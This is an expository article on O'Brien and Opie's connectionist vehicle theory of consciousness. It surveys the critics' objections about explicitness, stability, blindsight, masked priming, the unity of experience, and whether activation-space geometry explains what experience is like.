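# O'Brien and Opie's Connectionist Vehicle Theory of Consciousness and Its Critics

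## Can a brain pattern be conscious whatever it does?

The connectionist vehicle theory, which the philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie proposed in the 1990s, is an account of what makes a mental state conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be in it. It builds on connectionism, the view that thinking is the activity of many neural networks, each made up of simple, linked units. When a network receives an input, activity passes among its units until it settles into a stable pattern. O'Brien and Opie (1999), in *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience*, identify each conscious experience with a stable pattern of this kind in the brain. The pattern is a representational vehicle, a physical thing that carries a content, and on their view the content is conscious because of what the vehicle is. According to rival process theories, a content is conscious because of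 what its vehicle does, such as guiding speech or entering memory. The vehicle theory therefore implies that a pattern with no influence on any other network could still be an experience. The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the work as a target article, together with commentaries by other researchers, several of whom found this implication incredible. Others argued that the theory's key terms, "explicit" and "stable", can be understood only by what a pattern does.

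### Experience as a cause

The main argument for a vehicle theory concerns causation. O'Brien and Opie set it out in full in *Cognitive Science and Phenomenal Consciousness* (1997) and relied on it again in *Putting Content into a Vehicle Theory of Consciousness* (1999), their reply to the commentators.

Process theorists typically hold that a pain is conscious because its vehicle has wide access to the rest of the brain's machinery. O'Brien and Opie ask what this access consists of. The philosopher Daniel Dennett likens it to fame. On his view, a content is conscious when its vehicle has won a competition for influence and is actually shaping memory and behaviour. The reactions to a pain then make up the felt pain, whereas most people take the pain to cause reactions such as wincing and complaining. David Chalmers, another philosopher, requires only that a content be available to play a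 wide role in the brain, not that it actually do so.

O'Brien and Opie's 1997 paper rejects the milder answer, that a vehicle is conscious if it is available to have wide effects. Whether a vehicle has such effects depends on what the system meets next, and any active vehicle could become influential given the right inputs and tasks. All active vehicles are available in this sense, so availability cannot distinguish the few that are conscious. Only actual effects could do that. But if an experience consists of its effects, it cannot cause them, which contradicts the ordinary view that pain causes its effects. A vehicle theory avoids this problem because it allows the pattern to exist before it has any influence.

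The step from availability to actual effects is weak. A wine glass and an anvil would each break under some conditions, but only the glass is fragile, and its present structure makes it fragile even while it sits on the shelf. Brain patterns can likewise differ in availability because of the brain's present structure. O'Brien and Opie say that a pattern's influence on other networks depends on how the brain connects them, and those connections are already in place. They also treat a network's stored knowledge as a capacity that rests on its connection weights, the adjustable strengths of the links between units. If they can appeal to capacities there, Chalmers can appeal to them too. He still needs to explain how much availability is enough, but the distinction can be real even if its boundary is vague.

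Some of the argument survives. If present structure makes a pattern available, then the pattern and the wiring seem to cause the wince, and "availability" merely describes what they would cause. A theorist who wants the experience itself to cause the wince therefore has a reason to identify it with that physical basis, which comes close to a vehicle theory. But the argument overstates the problem for Dennett's version. A singer's fame consists in many people knowing her name, and it still leads to invitations. Similarly, an experience made up of early reactions can cause later ones, though not the reactions that compose it. So the argument shows that process theories revise the ordinary picture, but not that only a vehicle theory lets experience cause behaviour.

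### The idle pattern

In a joint commentary, Dennett and Chris Westbury ask whether stable patterns that play no discernible role in guiding even potential behaviour would be experiences just because they are stable, and if so, why. They also dispute the target article's account of timing, which explains the felt simultaneity of two experiences by the simultaneity of their vehicles. They argue that two patterns can coincide in the brain without seeming simultaneous to the subject, because the larger system also has to detect the coincidence, rightly or wrongly, or at least not signal a gap.

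In the timing case, experiencing two things as simultaneous may well require a further representation, beyond two experiences that happen together, but it does not follow that each of the two experiences requires one. A more fundamental question is whether an idle pattern can be conscious. O'Brien and Opie have to answer yes, since they say outright that experience can exist without effects between networks. Their causal argument does not support that answer. It favors a vehicle theory because experience seems to be a robust cause of thought and action, but an idle pattern causes neither. Daniel Gilman, then at the US National Institute of Mental Health, illustrates the problem by asking whether a network of 28 cells, stable in a laboratory dish, is conscious, and if so, of what.

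Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, bases a similar objection on introspection. A person choosing apples can pick the redder one, and can also notice that an apple only appeared redder. To notice this, the brain needs extra machinery that represents its own perceptual states. McDermott argues that, on the vehicle theory, all of that machinery operates after the experience and contributes nothing to it, so the report could be removed without changing the experience. There would then be no reason for humans to have better introspective access to their experiences than chickens have to theirs, and most human experiences might be beyond introspection.

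The target article contains part of an answer. O'Brien and Opie hold that only stable patterns can pass usable information from one network to another. If so, a network that produces a report of seeing red must draw on stable patterns, which on their theory are experiences, and the link between experience and report is causal and has a mechanism. But this mechanism works the same way for every stable pattern, so it cannot explain why a person reports one pattern and never another, or what the apple-chooser has that the chicken lacks. To explain that, the vehicle theorist has to borrow a theory of self-representation from process theorists. McDermott predicts that a process theory alone would then be used to explain what people say about their experience and to treat their brain conditions, while the vehicle theory would still be said to explain what experience really is. Neither theory would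 need the other. He compares this to having one theory of apparent economic value, which explains everything that happens in markets, and a second theory of "real" value.

The psychologists Josef Perner and Zoltan Dienes draw a stricter conclusion, that consciousness of a fact requires a second, higher-order representation of the mental state that presents the fact. They infer this from the observation that nobody could sincerely claim to be conscious of a banana's being yellow while having no idea whether they saw it, heard about it or simply knew it. But a sincere claim is already a report, so a vehicle theorist can agree that reporting needs the higher-order state and deny that experiencing does. McDermott's objection is harder to answer because he asks what purpose a theory of unreported experience would serve, without assuming that such experience is impossible.

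### Lloyd's one-second brain

Dan Lloyd, a philosopher who had proposed a similar theory before 1999, offers a thought experiment in its favour. Scientists build a brain out of neural tissue, complete with memories of high school, float it in a vat and feed it fake inputs. They made it less than a second ago and will switch it off before it finishes reading a sentence. Lloyd considers it evident that the brain is fully conscious while it exists, in the same state as an ordinary brain over a matching period. Since its states lack the usual causes and will lack the usual effects, he concludes that experience does not depend on any relation to anything else.

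The case proves less than that. It removes the brain's past, future and surroundings but leaves every connection between its networks in place. A process theorist who thinks consciousness depends on signals passing within the brain can accept that this brain is conscious, provided the fraction of a second is long enough for the signals to travel. Dennett could add that there is no experience in an interval too short for any reaction. The case also doesn't show whether a pattern would be conscious if it were cut off from the rest of a working brain.

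O'Brien and Opie describe experience as the brain's explicit representation of information in stable patterns. Lloyd advises them to drop the words "explicit representation of information". The vat brain's memories seem to be about a high school, but it never had any contact with one, so on most accounts of representation its states represent nothing outside it. If it is conscious all the same, experience is not a kind of representation. His allies O'Brien and Opie cannot easily agree, because they say that the information a pattern encodes constitutes what the experience is like. On their view, if a pattern gets its content from its causal history, two physically identical patterns with different histories would carry different contents and so be different experiences. The theory would then no longer be about vehicles alone.

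In a note to the target article, O'Brien and Opie suggest a possible solution, that content might rest on a similarity of structure between activation patterns and the things they represent. They developed the idea in *Notes Toward a Structuralist Theory of Mental Representation* (2004). Roughly, a set of patterns represents colours if the relations among the patterns mirror the relations among the colours, with similar colours having similar patterns. A brain in a vat could have that structure without any history. However, a pattern's content would then depend partly on which other patterns the network can produce. The proposal is still a vehicle theory, because content depends on how patterns are related and not on their effects, but it gives up the claim that one pattern, taken alone, determines what it is like to have it.

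### What makes a representation explicit

O'Brien and Opie restrict their claim about consciousness to explicit representation, in which a physically distinct object carries a single content. They count settled patterns as explicit, but not connection weights. If the difference between explicit and inexplicit representation turned out to depend on use, the vehicle theory would be a process theory.

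Hugh Clapin, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, argues that connection weights meet Dennett's definition of explicitness. The definition requires a physically structured object in the right place, with an interpretation and some way of reading it. The weights are a physical structure between the network's inputs and outputs, and activity at the inputs reads them.

The obvious reply is that weights store everything in superposition. Each weight contributes to every item the network knows, so no item has a separate physical object. Clapin answers with two examples. A recording of an orchestra superposes all the instruments in one signal, yet people would call it an explicit record of the music. His second example is a three-layer network whose input units fall into two groups, each receiving a different input at the same time. Activity from both groups flows into the middle layer, where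 a single pattern represents both inputs on the same units, so activation patterns can superpose contents too.

Clapin thinks the only remaining difference between activation patterns and connection weights is how easily the system can use the information in them. Other parts of the system can use the information in an activation pattern for many purposes, while information in the weights stays where it is. But then whether information is explicit depends on how easily the rest of the system can use it. If a creature could use the information in its weights more easily than the information in its activation patterns, the weights would be explicit and, on this theory, conscious.

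O'Brien and Opie's defence appeals to physical resources. In a trained network, the same weights store the whole range of contents, whereas each settled pattern is a distinct physical state that the network has to abandon to produce the next. That is a real difference, and it can be stated without mentioning use. For the two-input network, a defender can say that the middle layer carries one compound content, this input together with that one. But one could also say that the weights carry a single compound content, namely everything the network has learned. The defence therefore needs a rule for counting contents that does not depend on what the system can do with them separately. In the target article, O'Brien and Opie assert that no activation pattern ever represents more than one content, but they do not state such a rule.

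Jürgen Schröder, of the Hanse Institute for Advanced Study in Germany, reaches the same conclusion as Clapin by considering an encrypted text. The text is explicit if judged by its structure, since every word has a definite place, but not if judged by what a reader can get from it without the key. Schröder follows the cognitive scientist David Kirsh, who resolves such conflicts by making ease of reading part of the definition of "explicit". Under that definition, a stable pattern is not explicit merely because it is stable. However, a vehicle theorist may reject Kirsh's definition and keep a purely structural one, since no one has the sole right to define the word.

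The philosopher Jennifer Church doubts that a pattern of firing is a "discrete object" in any sense that the structure of the neurons is not, and she suspects that the theory depends on stability rather than explicitness. The objection from explicitness thus succeeds against the theory's wording, but the theory can survive it by referring directly to settled patterns. However, explicitness was the theory's stated reason why it mattered whether a pattern had settled. Church suggests that stable events matter because stable causal roles need them, which would be a process theorist's reason.

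### Why the pattern must be stable

A network is stable when its neurons are firing simultaneously at a constant rate. O'Brien and Opie give several reasons for thinking that consciousness requires stability. While activity is still changing rapidly, there is no determinate pattern that could have a fixed interpretation. Neurons without input fire at random, even in dreamless sleep, so if all activity counted, dreamless sleep would be full of experience. Stability also matters for communication between networks, because a network cannot finish processing unless its input is steady, so a network that has not settled cannot help another to settle. They account for the smooth flow of experience by arguing that real networks can settle many times a second, and that the subject may experience a rapid series of stable states as a continuous stream.

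In many connectionist models, a network starts processing its inputs before they have settled. The psychologists Axel Cleeremans and Luis Jiménez conclude that every state a network passes through, whether or not it is stable, has effects and represents something. This is compatible with the claim that a network needs stable input to finish its work, since it could still start on changing input. But it undercuts the claim that only stable patterns communicate. It also weakens the claim that only stable patterns are determinate, because a changing network has a definite pattern of activity at every moment, just as a moving car has a position.

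The comparison with the car is imperfect for neurons. A firing rate is a number of spikes over an interval, and activity that changes greatly within the interval has no single rate. Whether activity counts as stable therefore depends on the length of the interval, about which the target article is vague. Gilman complains that without a time scale the definition cannot guide an experiment. He adds that the timing of spikes within a train carries information that a simple rate leaves out, and that a network firing at its normal background rate looks reasonably stable and so ought to be conscious. Tamás Pólya and László Tarnay, of Janus Pannonius University in Hungary, ask how long a pattern must last, which is a version of the ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap. Vagueness alone would not refute the theory, since most biological kinds lack sharp boundaries. Their more serious objection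 is that finding the right duration would require comparing patterns with experiences, and the available evidence of experience is introspection and verbal report, which on the theory itself can miss a good deal.

A natural way to set the minimum duration of a stable pattern is to ask how long it must last to affect the next network. Chris Mortensen, a colleague of O'Brien and Opie at Adelaide, interprets them this way, counting a pattern as stable if it lasts long enough for its module to produce an output. This gives a usable number but abandons the vehicle theory, because stability now depends on what the pattern does.

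Dennett and Westbury generalise the problem. A network might alternate between two patterns every ten milliseconds while a second network samples it every twenty, so that the second receives the same pattern each time. They argue that a repeating cycle has its own stability, which is detectable only by sampling at the right place and frequency. A sampling network may also put slightly different states into one category, and so register constancy that the source lacks. Stability, they say, is as much a property of the sampler as of what it samples. This is wrong about constant firing, since whether neurons fire at a constant rate doesn't depend on anything sampling them, but it is right about the kind of stability that lets networks communicate. The intrinsic stability of constant firing suits a vehicle theory, but the argument from communication supports only stability relative to a sampler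 and gives no reason to single out the intrinsic kind.

Two commentators who favour vehicle theories would drop the requirement that conscious patterns be stable. Lloyd sees no reason to call a brain state unconscious if it changes slowly in a constant direction. He prefers William James's comparison of consciousness to a bird's life, made up of flights as well as perchings. The flights are hard to remember and report only because they are fleeting. George Reeke of Rockefeller University holds that experience is never stable and that, by basic information theory, a stable signal carries no information. The information argument applies only to a signal that never changes. A series of stable states does carry information if the receiver cannot predict which will come next. Reeke anticipates this reply but finds it simpler to allow that changing patterns can be conscious.

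That amendment removes the problems of both duration and sampling, but it brings back the problem of dreamless sleep. If any activity is enough for consciousness, the random firing of a sleeping brain is experience that leaves no memory, and Lloyd's explanation of the forgotten flights would apply to it too. O'Brien and Opie cite a middle position from the connectionist David Rumelhart and colleagues (1986), who took the contents of consciousness to be an average of activity over a few hundred milliseconds. An average exists whether or not the network has settled, so O'Brien and Opie would still need another way to exclude noise. The argument from sleep is the strongest one for requiring stability, but it supports only the conclusion that the activity must have some order.

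Bruce Mangan of the University of California, Berkeley, who also supports a vehicle theory, objects that networks yield the most information once they have fully settled. He finds no evidence or theoretical reason to think that the brain's unconscious networks forgo this advantage. As stated, the objection assumes that some networks settle and stay unconscious, which O'Brien and Opie deny. They hold that every network that settles adds an element to experience, and that only the settling itself and the knowledge in the connection weights are unconscious, so no network forgoes the advantage. But if settling is as useful as Mangan says, it must be very common, and on their theory experience would have to include the result of every intermediate step that ends in a stable pattern.

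### Mixed theories

In *Vehicles, Processes, and Neo-Classical Revival* (2004), the philosopher Fernando Martínez-Manrique challenged O'Brien and Opie's view that connectionists can adopt a vehicle theory but classicists, who hold that thinking is the manipulation of symbols, must adopt a process theory. He argued that this leaves classicists too few options. In his view, a classicist might explain consciousness by differences between types of representation. O'Brien and Opie replied in *Vehicle, Process, and Hybrid Theories of Consciousness* (2004) that this position is better understood as a hybrid of vehicle and process theories.

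Hybrid theories already appeared in the 1999 commentaries. Perner and Dienes remark that their own account is in a way a vehicle theory, because having the right higher-order representation makes a person conscious of something. Yet such a representation can arise only in a system that does enough with its first-order states to count as thinking. Someone who holds such a theory can say that the 28 cells in the dish feel nothing and still maintain, against a pure process theory, that the same effects produced by the wrong kind of vehicle would not be experience. But they give up the simple order of explanation in the 1997 argument, in which the experience is complete before any of its effects begin.

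## Does the evidence from psychology and neurology fit the theory?

If every settled pattern in the brain's networks is an experience, one clear case of a settled pattern without an experience refutes the theory. In 1999 most psychologists believed they had many such cases. In *A Defence of Cartesian Materialism*, O'Brien and Opie (1999) call the belief that the brain explicitly represents information the person never experiences the "dissociation thesis", and they admit that it is orthodoxy.

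No experiment of the time directly observed a stable firing pattern without experience. A typical study showed that a stimulus had affected people's behaviour although they denied noticing it. Treating this as an example of such a pattern requires two inferences, one from the effect on behaviour to a stable pattern that produced it, and another from the denial to a lack of experience. O'Brien and Opie mostly attack the second. Church points out that the first is also open to doubt, since nothing about these studies shows that the information was in firing patterns rather than in the background wiring. O'Brien and Opie do not try to refute the studies, only to show that it is reasonable to reserve judgement.

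### Blindsight

Damage to the primary visual (striate) cortex leaves a person blind in part of the visual field. Some of these patients can still point to a flash in the blind area, or tell shapes apart when an experimenter makes them guess. Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues (1974) tested a patient known as D.B. by showing him one of two stimuli and asking which had appeared. He could distinguish all three pairs they tried if the stimuli were large and bright enough and shown for long enough. He told Xs from Os well above chance while insisting that he saw nothing and was only guessing. Other patients' results varied considerably, and many scored at chance.

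O'Brien and Opie offer an anatomical explanation and a psychological one. The anatomical one comes from Campion and colleagues (1983), who suggested that light from the stimulus scatters into healthy parts of the visual field, or that some striate cortex survives the damage. When they tested a patient who was blind in half of his visual field, his ability to locate a light, his awareness of it and the amount of scatter all varied together.

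The psychological explanation is that patients have faint and peculiar experiences, and use them. When pressed, D.B. said that he perhaps had a feeling that the O was "smooth" and the X "jagged". A feeling of jaggedness is enough for him to pass the test without seeing an X. At other times he spoke of "moving waves" and of things popping out a couple of inches. After a series that included blank trials, he remarked unprompted that maybe there had sometimes been no stimulus. Another patient, E.Y., was densely blind when asked what he saw, but responded across almost the whole visual field when asked to report merely being "aware" of something.

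Robert Kentridge, a psychologist at the University of Durham, replied that later experiments had ruled out scattered light and islands of spared cortex as explanations of blindsight. A brain-imaging study had also found that stimuli in the blind field activated visual areas beyond the striate cortex while the damaged area showed no activity. These findings do little harm to the vehicle theory, which allows any network that settles to produce experience. Kentridge's evidence about patients' reports is more damaging. Experimenters had asked patients after every trial whether they had had any experience at all, and the patients still judged correctly on trials where they said no. Neither poor memory nor a narrow reading of the word "see" can explain that.

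Researchers have since argued about what such a "no" means. Signal detection theory treats a person's ability to tell a stimulus from noise separately from their readiness to say yes. Internal evidence is stronger on average when a stimulus is present than when there is only noise, and the person says yes when the evidence passes a threshold called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is z(H) − z(F), where H is the proportion of stimulus trials that get a yes, F is the proportion of blank trials that get one, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. In the simplest version of the model, someone with a d′ of 1 and a very strict criterion might say yes on 2.3% of stimulus trials and 0.1% of blank trials. The same person would be right about 76% of the time if asked instead which of two presentations contained the stimulus. They would look like a blindsight patient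 but would only have weak vision and a reluctance to say yes.

Ian Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, argues that patients with blindsight see consciously, but so badly and so strangely that they hesitate to call it seeing. He had earlier raised the same "problem of the criterion" against unconscious perception in general, in a debate with Ned Block (Phillips and Block 2016). Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) provided experimental support. They first reproduced the usual blindsight results in a patient, GR. They then had GR grade the clarity of each experience instead of answering yes or no, and concluded that GR's vision was conscious but severely degraded.

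Kentridge had already cited a study by Azzopardi and Cowey (1997) against explanations of this type. They found that a patient's sensitivity (d′) was lower when he answered yes or no than when he chose between two presentations. If his criterion were fixed, d′ should be the same in both tasks. The review *The nature of blindsight* (2022) describes the reply that patients' criteria are unstable. A criterion that drifts from trial to trial adds noise to yes-or-no answers but not to a direct comparison of two presentations.

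Michel and Lau (2021), in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that some patients keep some awareness of certain stimuli, but reply that a shift in criterion can be a change in perception, not just in willingness to report. They also hold that in other cases awareness was clearly worse than the patient's visual sensitivity would predict, and that this relative gap is what makes blindsight important.

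Whether blindsight is unconscious vision or degraded conscious vision remains disputed. The 2022 review presents the two as rival hypotheses, while *Have I Been Touched?* (2024), a review of tactile awareness, still describes blindsight as responding without any phenomenal experience. The 2024 review adds that blindsight occurs even in people who have lost a whole hemisphere of cortex. This counts against spared striate tissue as a general explanation, but not against the possibility that faint experience is produced elsewhere.

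If Phillips is right, blindsight doesn't threaten the vehicle theory, but if Michel and Lau are right, the brain uses more visual information than the patient experiences, and O'Brien and Opie need to explain what carries the extra information. Kentridge suggested an answer for them, based on people with cortical colour blindness. These people cannot tell hues apart even when forced to guess, but they easily see a figure that differs from its background in colour but not brightness. Kentridge proposes that one network extracts shape from colour differences without making the hue explicit, so the patient experiences a shape but no colour. Similarly, in blindsight, the networks that guide action might use visual information to produce an explicit representation of an action, so the patient would experience an urge to answer "X" but nothing visual.

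That fits D.B.'s talk of feelings rather well, and it saves the theory by denying that the missing content was ever explicit. But the information has to pass through several networks between the eye and the answer. If only settled networks can pass on usable information, as O'Brien and Opie hold, every stage should add some experience of its own.

### Masked words and shapes

A second group of experiments used people with undamaged brains. Anthony Marcel (1983) flashed a word, then quickly showed a pattern, called a mask, that makes the word hard to see. He shortened the interval between word and mask until each participant had difficulty deciding whether there had been a word. He then set the interval 5 to 10 milliseconds below that threshold and asked which of two new words was more like the hidden one, in meaning or in appearance. Participants did better than chance. Some said they felt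 silly judging a word they had not seen, and had just picked the answer that "felt right".

O'Brien and Opie answer that 5 to 10 milliseconds is a very small margin. Visibility fluctuates, so a word just below threshold will sometimes become visible, and those few trials might produce the whole effect. They also cite Purcell and colleagues (1983), who found that participants' eyes were better adapted to the light during the main trials than during the threshold trials, so they could identify the hidden item more often than expected from the threshold.

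Josef Perner and Zoltan Dienes object that Marcel had dealt with both points. In one experiment he mixed threshold trials in with the main ones, so any drift in light adaptation would affect both. In another, masked words influenced responses to later words (an effect called priming) as much as unmasked words did. If participants had glimpsed the masked word on one trial in ten, and only glimpsed words had any effect, the average effect should have been about a tenth of that of a clearly visible word. Equal effects are therefore very hard to explain by occasional glimpses.

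Perner and Dienes also cite Neumann and Klotz (1994), who used masked geometric shapes. Participants could not detect the shapes (d′ was zero), but the shapes still changed how fast they responded. This is better evidence than Marcel's because a strict criterion cannot explain it. Someone who saw the shapes faintly but was reluctant to say yes would rarely say yes, but would still have a d′ above zero. The detection test may have been less sensitive than the measurement of reaction time, since a true d′ slightly above zero is hard to distinguish from zero. Still, it would be strange to posit an experience that doesn't help a person detect its object at all.

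The vehicle theorist would do better to deny that the shape produced a stable pattern. The mask may interrupt the network before it settles, while the unsettled activity still affects the networks that prepare the response. This fits Cleeremans and Jiménez's point about unsettled networks and allows for priming without experience. O'Brien and Opie would have to give up their claim that only stable patterns communicate meaningfully, but they could keep their claim about which patterns are conscious. Mortensen suggests instead that a masked stimulus changes connection weights without being experienced. He thinks this is simpler than saying that people are conscious of masked stimuli without knowing it.

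### Unattended speech and unspoken rules

In dichotic listening, people hear different speech in each ear and attend to one side. Lackner and Garrett (1972) asked participants to paraphrase ambiguous sentences heard in one ear while a context favouring one meaning played in the other. The context influenced the paraphrases, though no participant could report anything systematic about it afterwards. O'Brien and Opie attribute the result to attention slipping briefly to the other ear. They have good evidence for this, as three studies that controlled attention more tightly failed to find the effect. Richard Corteen, who had helped to develop the method, also wrote in 1986 that he had never been sure his participants lacked "some momentary awareness" of the critical words.

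The appeal to brief, forgotten experience can be abused to explain away any denial that an experience occurred. Dennett holds that there is often no fact about whether a content was unconscious or was conscious and instantly forgotten. His example is an illusion in which a red spot flashes and then a green one flashes a short distance away, and people report a single spot that moves and changes colour on the way. They may have experienced two stationary spots and misremembered them, or the brain may have added the movement before any experience began. O'Brien and Opie reply that on their theory the difference is detectable. If the visual cortex produces a separate vehicle for a stationary green spot before it produces the one for the moving spot, the person experienced the stationary spot and forgot it. A scanner might find that separate vehicle, but anyone who treats it as a forgotten experience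 has already assumed that vehicles are experiences, so the scan could not also be evidence for that assumption.

Research on artificial grammar is less of a problem for the theory. Arthur Reber (1967) had people memorise letter strings that followed hidden rules and then judge whether new strings were grammatical. They did well above chance but could not state the rules. Later studies found that participants could report fragments, such as familiar pairs and triples of letters, and Dulany and colleagues (1984) found that these imperfect conscious rules were enough to account for the imperfect judgements. O'Brien and Opie rely on these later studies but hardly need to, because, as Perner and Dienes observe, the theory predicts unconscious learning of relations among stimuli, since learning changes the unconscious connection weights.

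### Stable activity that nobody seems to feel

Some objections do not depend on laboratory tasks. Cleeremans and Jiménez point to stable patterns across the light receptors of the retina, which people seem incapable of ever becoming directly aware of. Gilman extends the objection to the relay station between the retina and the cortex, the early visual cortex and the networks behind reflexes. Fast automatic networks respond very consistently, so on this theory they should be excellent candidates for consciousness, yet few people would say they are conscious. The contents of early visual networks also seem wrong for conscious experience. These networks represent where light falls on the retina, which changes with every eye movement, whereas the room a person experiences stays still.

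Jürgen Schröder extends the point using David Marr's influential theory of vision (1982), in which early stages represent light intensities and the places where intensity changes. Nobody seems to be aware of these contents, yet a scientist who accepts the theory has reason to believe the representations exist. Velmans (1999), in *Neural activation, information, and phenomenal consciousness*, likewise argues that unconscious representations can be well formed and causally active, and so explicit in the sense that matters for processing.

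O'Brien and Opie arrange experiences from concrete to abstract and match them to levels in the brain's hierarchy, so that low-level networks contribute the simplest elements, such as patches of colour and edges, and higher ones contribute depth, familiar faces and the understanding of speech. They also insist that much experience lies outside attention. Their account therefore suggests that early visual activity is conscious, and that people overlook it because they attend to objects.

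Blindsight makes it hard to accept that patterns of activity in the retina are experiences. A patient with damaged visual cortex usually has healthy eyes, and the retina still responds to light from the blind part of the field. If retinal patterns were experiences, the patient would still have them, and would be wrong to say that this part of the field had gone dark. By 1996 Lloyd had moved towards a narrower view, on which only a network's middle layer is conscious and the input layer is a precondition for sensory experience. This view would exclude the light receptors, but O'Brien and Opie regard it as a retreat, and it makes a pattern's position in the network matter as well as its stability.

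Joseph O'Rourke, a computer scientist at Smith College, raises a similar doubt about thought. A person says "I know her name, it will come to me", and five minutes later it does. According to the vehicle theory, the search in between involved no stable pattern representing anything about the name, unless the person was conscious of it. O'Rourke finds this "just barely" plausible. It would require five minutes of useful searching with no intermediate results, or intermediate results that the person experienced but didn't notice.

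### Many experiences at many sites

A brain contains hundreds or perhaps thousands of specialised networks, and many of them settle at any moment. O'Brien and Opie therefore accept that consciousness is a sum of many separate experiences, each produced in its own network. They compare this to a multitrack recording, in which each instrument has its own track. They contrast this view with Paul Churchland's proposal (1995) that a content becomes conscious only by entering one large loop between the cortex and part of the thalamus.

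O'Brien and Opie's main evidence is that brain damage can remove one element of experience and leave the rest. Semir Zeki describes a woman who lost the ability to see motion after damage outside the primary visual area. Tea seemed frozen as she poured it, and she could not tell when to stop because she did not see the level rise. She also had trouble following conversations because she could not see the speaker's mouth move. Her other visual abilities seemed normal, and she could still perceive motion by sound and touch. A patient of Oliver Sacks lost the sense of her body's position and felt disembodied. People with prosopagnosia can see the eyes, nose and mouth of a face, but no longer find even close relatives' faces familiar.

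O'Brien and Opie think the simplest explanation is that each damaged site used to generate the missing experience. The deficits fit both this view and Churchland's. If a motion area only supplies information to a central system, destroying it will still remove motion from experience and leave colour and shape intact. Distinguishing the two views would require a case in which the motion area kept working while cut off from the rest of the brain. The vehicle theory predicts that experience of motion would continue there, but the patient would presumably deny it. O'Brien and Opie believe Zeki's patient when she reports a loss, so they need a reason for not believing this patient too.

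A further problem is how so many separate experiences come to seem like one. O'Brien and Opie reply that unity requires only that the contents of the experiences agree, not that they arise in a single place or from a single mechanism. A typist, for example, sees, hears and feels a keystroke at the same time and in the same place. O'Brien and Opie say the timing is shared because the vehicles occur at the same time, and the place is shared because the vehicles represent the same location. Each visual element is also represented at a location, so when one network represents red at a certain spot and another represents roundness there, the person experiences a red, round thing. The networks need not be close together, just as the pattern that represents green grass need not be green. They suggest that the sense of being a single subject comes from the running story people tell about themselves,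 or from the senses all representing the world from the same point of view.

This removes the puzzle of how scattered brain areas can represent a single object, but it doesn't explain why the resulting experiences belong together. Two people in identical simulators could have visual and auditory experiences that matched perfectly in time, place and point of view, but what one person saw would not be joined to what the other heard. Something besides matching content must therefore join experiences within a single brain. The obvious candidate is the connections between networks, but the theory leaves these out because it makes each experience complete within its own network. The psychologist Richard Carlson similarly complains that O'Brien and Opie explain the "what" of consciousness but leave the "who" mostly unexplained.

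### One thing at a time

Max Coltheart, a psychologist at Macquarie University, denies that people are conscious of several things at once. He imagines a trainspotter who has just identified a train through binoculars when a stealth bomber appears above it. On O'Brien and Opie's theory, the stable patterns for train and plane can coexist, in which case the man is conscious of both. Coltheart says that he himself is only ever conscious of one thing at a time. O'Brien and Opie would say that the man is conscious of the train but not attending to it. Coltheart thinks everyone else would call such a representation unconscious, and that the supposedly radical theory is therefore the standard one in different words.

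O'Brien and Opie hold that attention heightens parts of an experience that is already there. On their account, attended information engages extra networks, which settle in turn and add more experience. They say that when we read, the words hold our attention, but we still experience the sounds in the room and the pressure of the chair. O'Rourke reports that he is not conscious of the chair until somebody mentions it. We can't tell by introspection who is right, because checking whether we feel the chair directs our attention to it.

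Still, O'Brien and Opie hold that there is something it is like to have an unattended representation, which the standard view denies, so the disagreement is not just about words. Other psychologists also don't use "conscious" to mean "attended". D.B. was trying his best to tell Xs from Os, and Marcel's participants were concentrating on a word they denied seeing. On the standard interpretation, these people attended to the stimulus without being conscious of it.

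Coltheart also objects that attention, on this account, has to be a process. Two patterns could each recruit extra networks at once, so if attention is limited to one object, some mechanism must choose between them. O'Brien and Opie can accept this with little change to their theory, because a process that selects which experiences to strengthen doesn't thereby make them experiences.

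## Could an artificial neural network be conscious on this theory?

If an experience is a settled pattern of activity, facts about the pattern should explain what the experience is like. O'Brien and Opie think they can, and they argue for this using geometry. Suppose a colour network has three units, each with an activity level between 0 and 1. It settles at (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) for red, (0.7, 0.3, 0.2) for orange and (0.1, 0.9, 0.3) for green. Each triple is a point in a three-dimensional activation space. By Pythagoras' theorem, red is about 0.28 from orange and 1.14 from green, and red looks more like orange than like green. A real network has far more units, so its space has far more dimensions, but distance is calculated in the same way. Such a space has room for the at least 10,000 colours people can tell apart and for their judgements about which of two colours is closer to a third.

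O'Brien and Opie trace the differences between the senses to differences between whole spaces, since no point in a colour space could be the sound of a trumpet. The number of neurons in a network fixes how many dimensions its space has. The wiring fixes the space's shape, roughly the arrangement of the patterns the network can produce. The number of dimensions is an odd basis for a difference in kind, since losing one neuron presumably doesn't turn colour into something else. Shape must therefore account for most of the difference between the senses, but the target article gives no measure of it.

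### Does matching structure explain experience?

A chemist who knows about H2O molecules can see why water flows and freezes. Nobody can see in the same way why a firing pattern should feel like anything, and it seems possible to imagine a creature that has the pattern and feels nothing. Philosophers call this the explanatory gap. O'Brien and Opie reply that learning more can limit what people can imagine. For example, a particle overtaking a photon is easy to picture until one learns relativity. If a single brain mechanism turned out to match the whole structure of experience, a creature with the mechanism but no experience might become just as hard to imagine. They claim only that their theory has the potential to close the gap.

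Martin Kurthen, of the University of Bonn, doubts that a resemblance between a brain state and an experience would show that they are identical. He argues that a brain state need not resemble the experience that goes with it, since a unified experience could depend on scattered and interrupted activity. Finding a resemblance would not stop anyone from imagining one without the other. Even if it did, we would know that the two always occur together, but not whether they are identical or related in some other way. Bram van Heuveln and Eric Dietrich, of Binghamton University, give the example of a car and its steering wheel, which reliably turn left together but are still two things.

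Scientists accept some identities, such as that of water and H2O, because they explain many correlations at once, and a theory of experience could be accepted for the same reason. Natika Newton (1999), in *Arguing about consciousness*, adds that anyone who calls the brain state without the experience logically possible is only stating a belief that the two are distinct. Newton still expects that the gap will never close completely. A person can regard a brain as a mechanism or perceive the world through it, but no single description captures both, just as none captures both the duck and the rabbit in the ambiguous drawing.

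Velmans poses a harder problem for the theory with a hypothetical network whose activation space is shaped unlike that of any human sense. A scientist could know the geometry of this space exactly and still have no idea what the network feels. Distances in the space can at best explain how experiences differ from one another, given that there are experiences.

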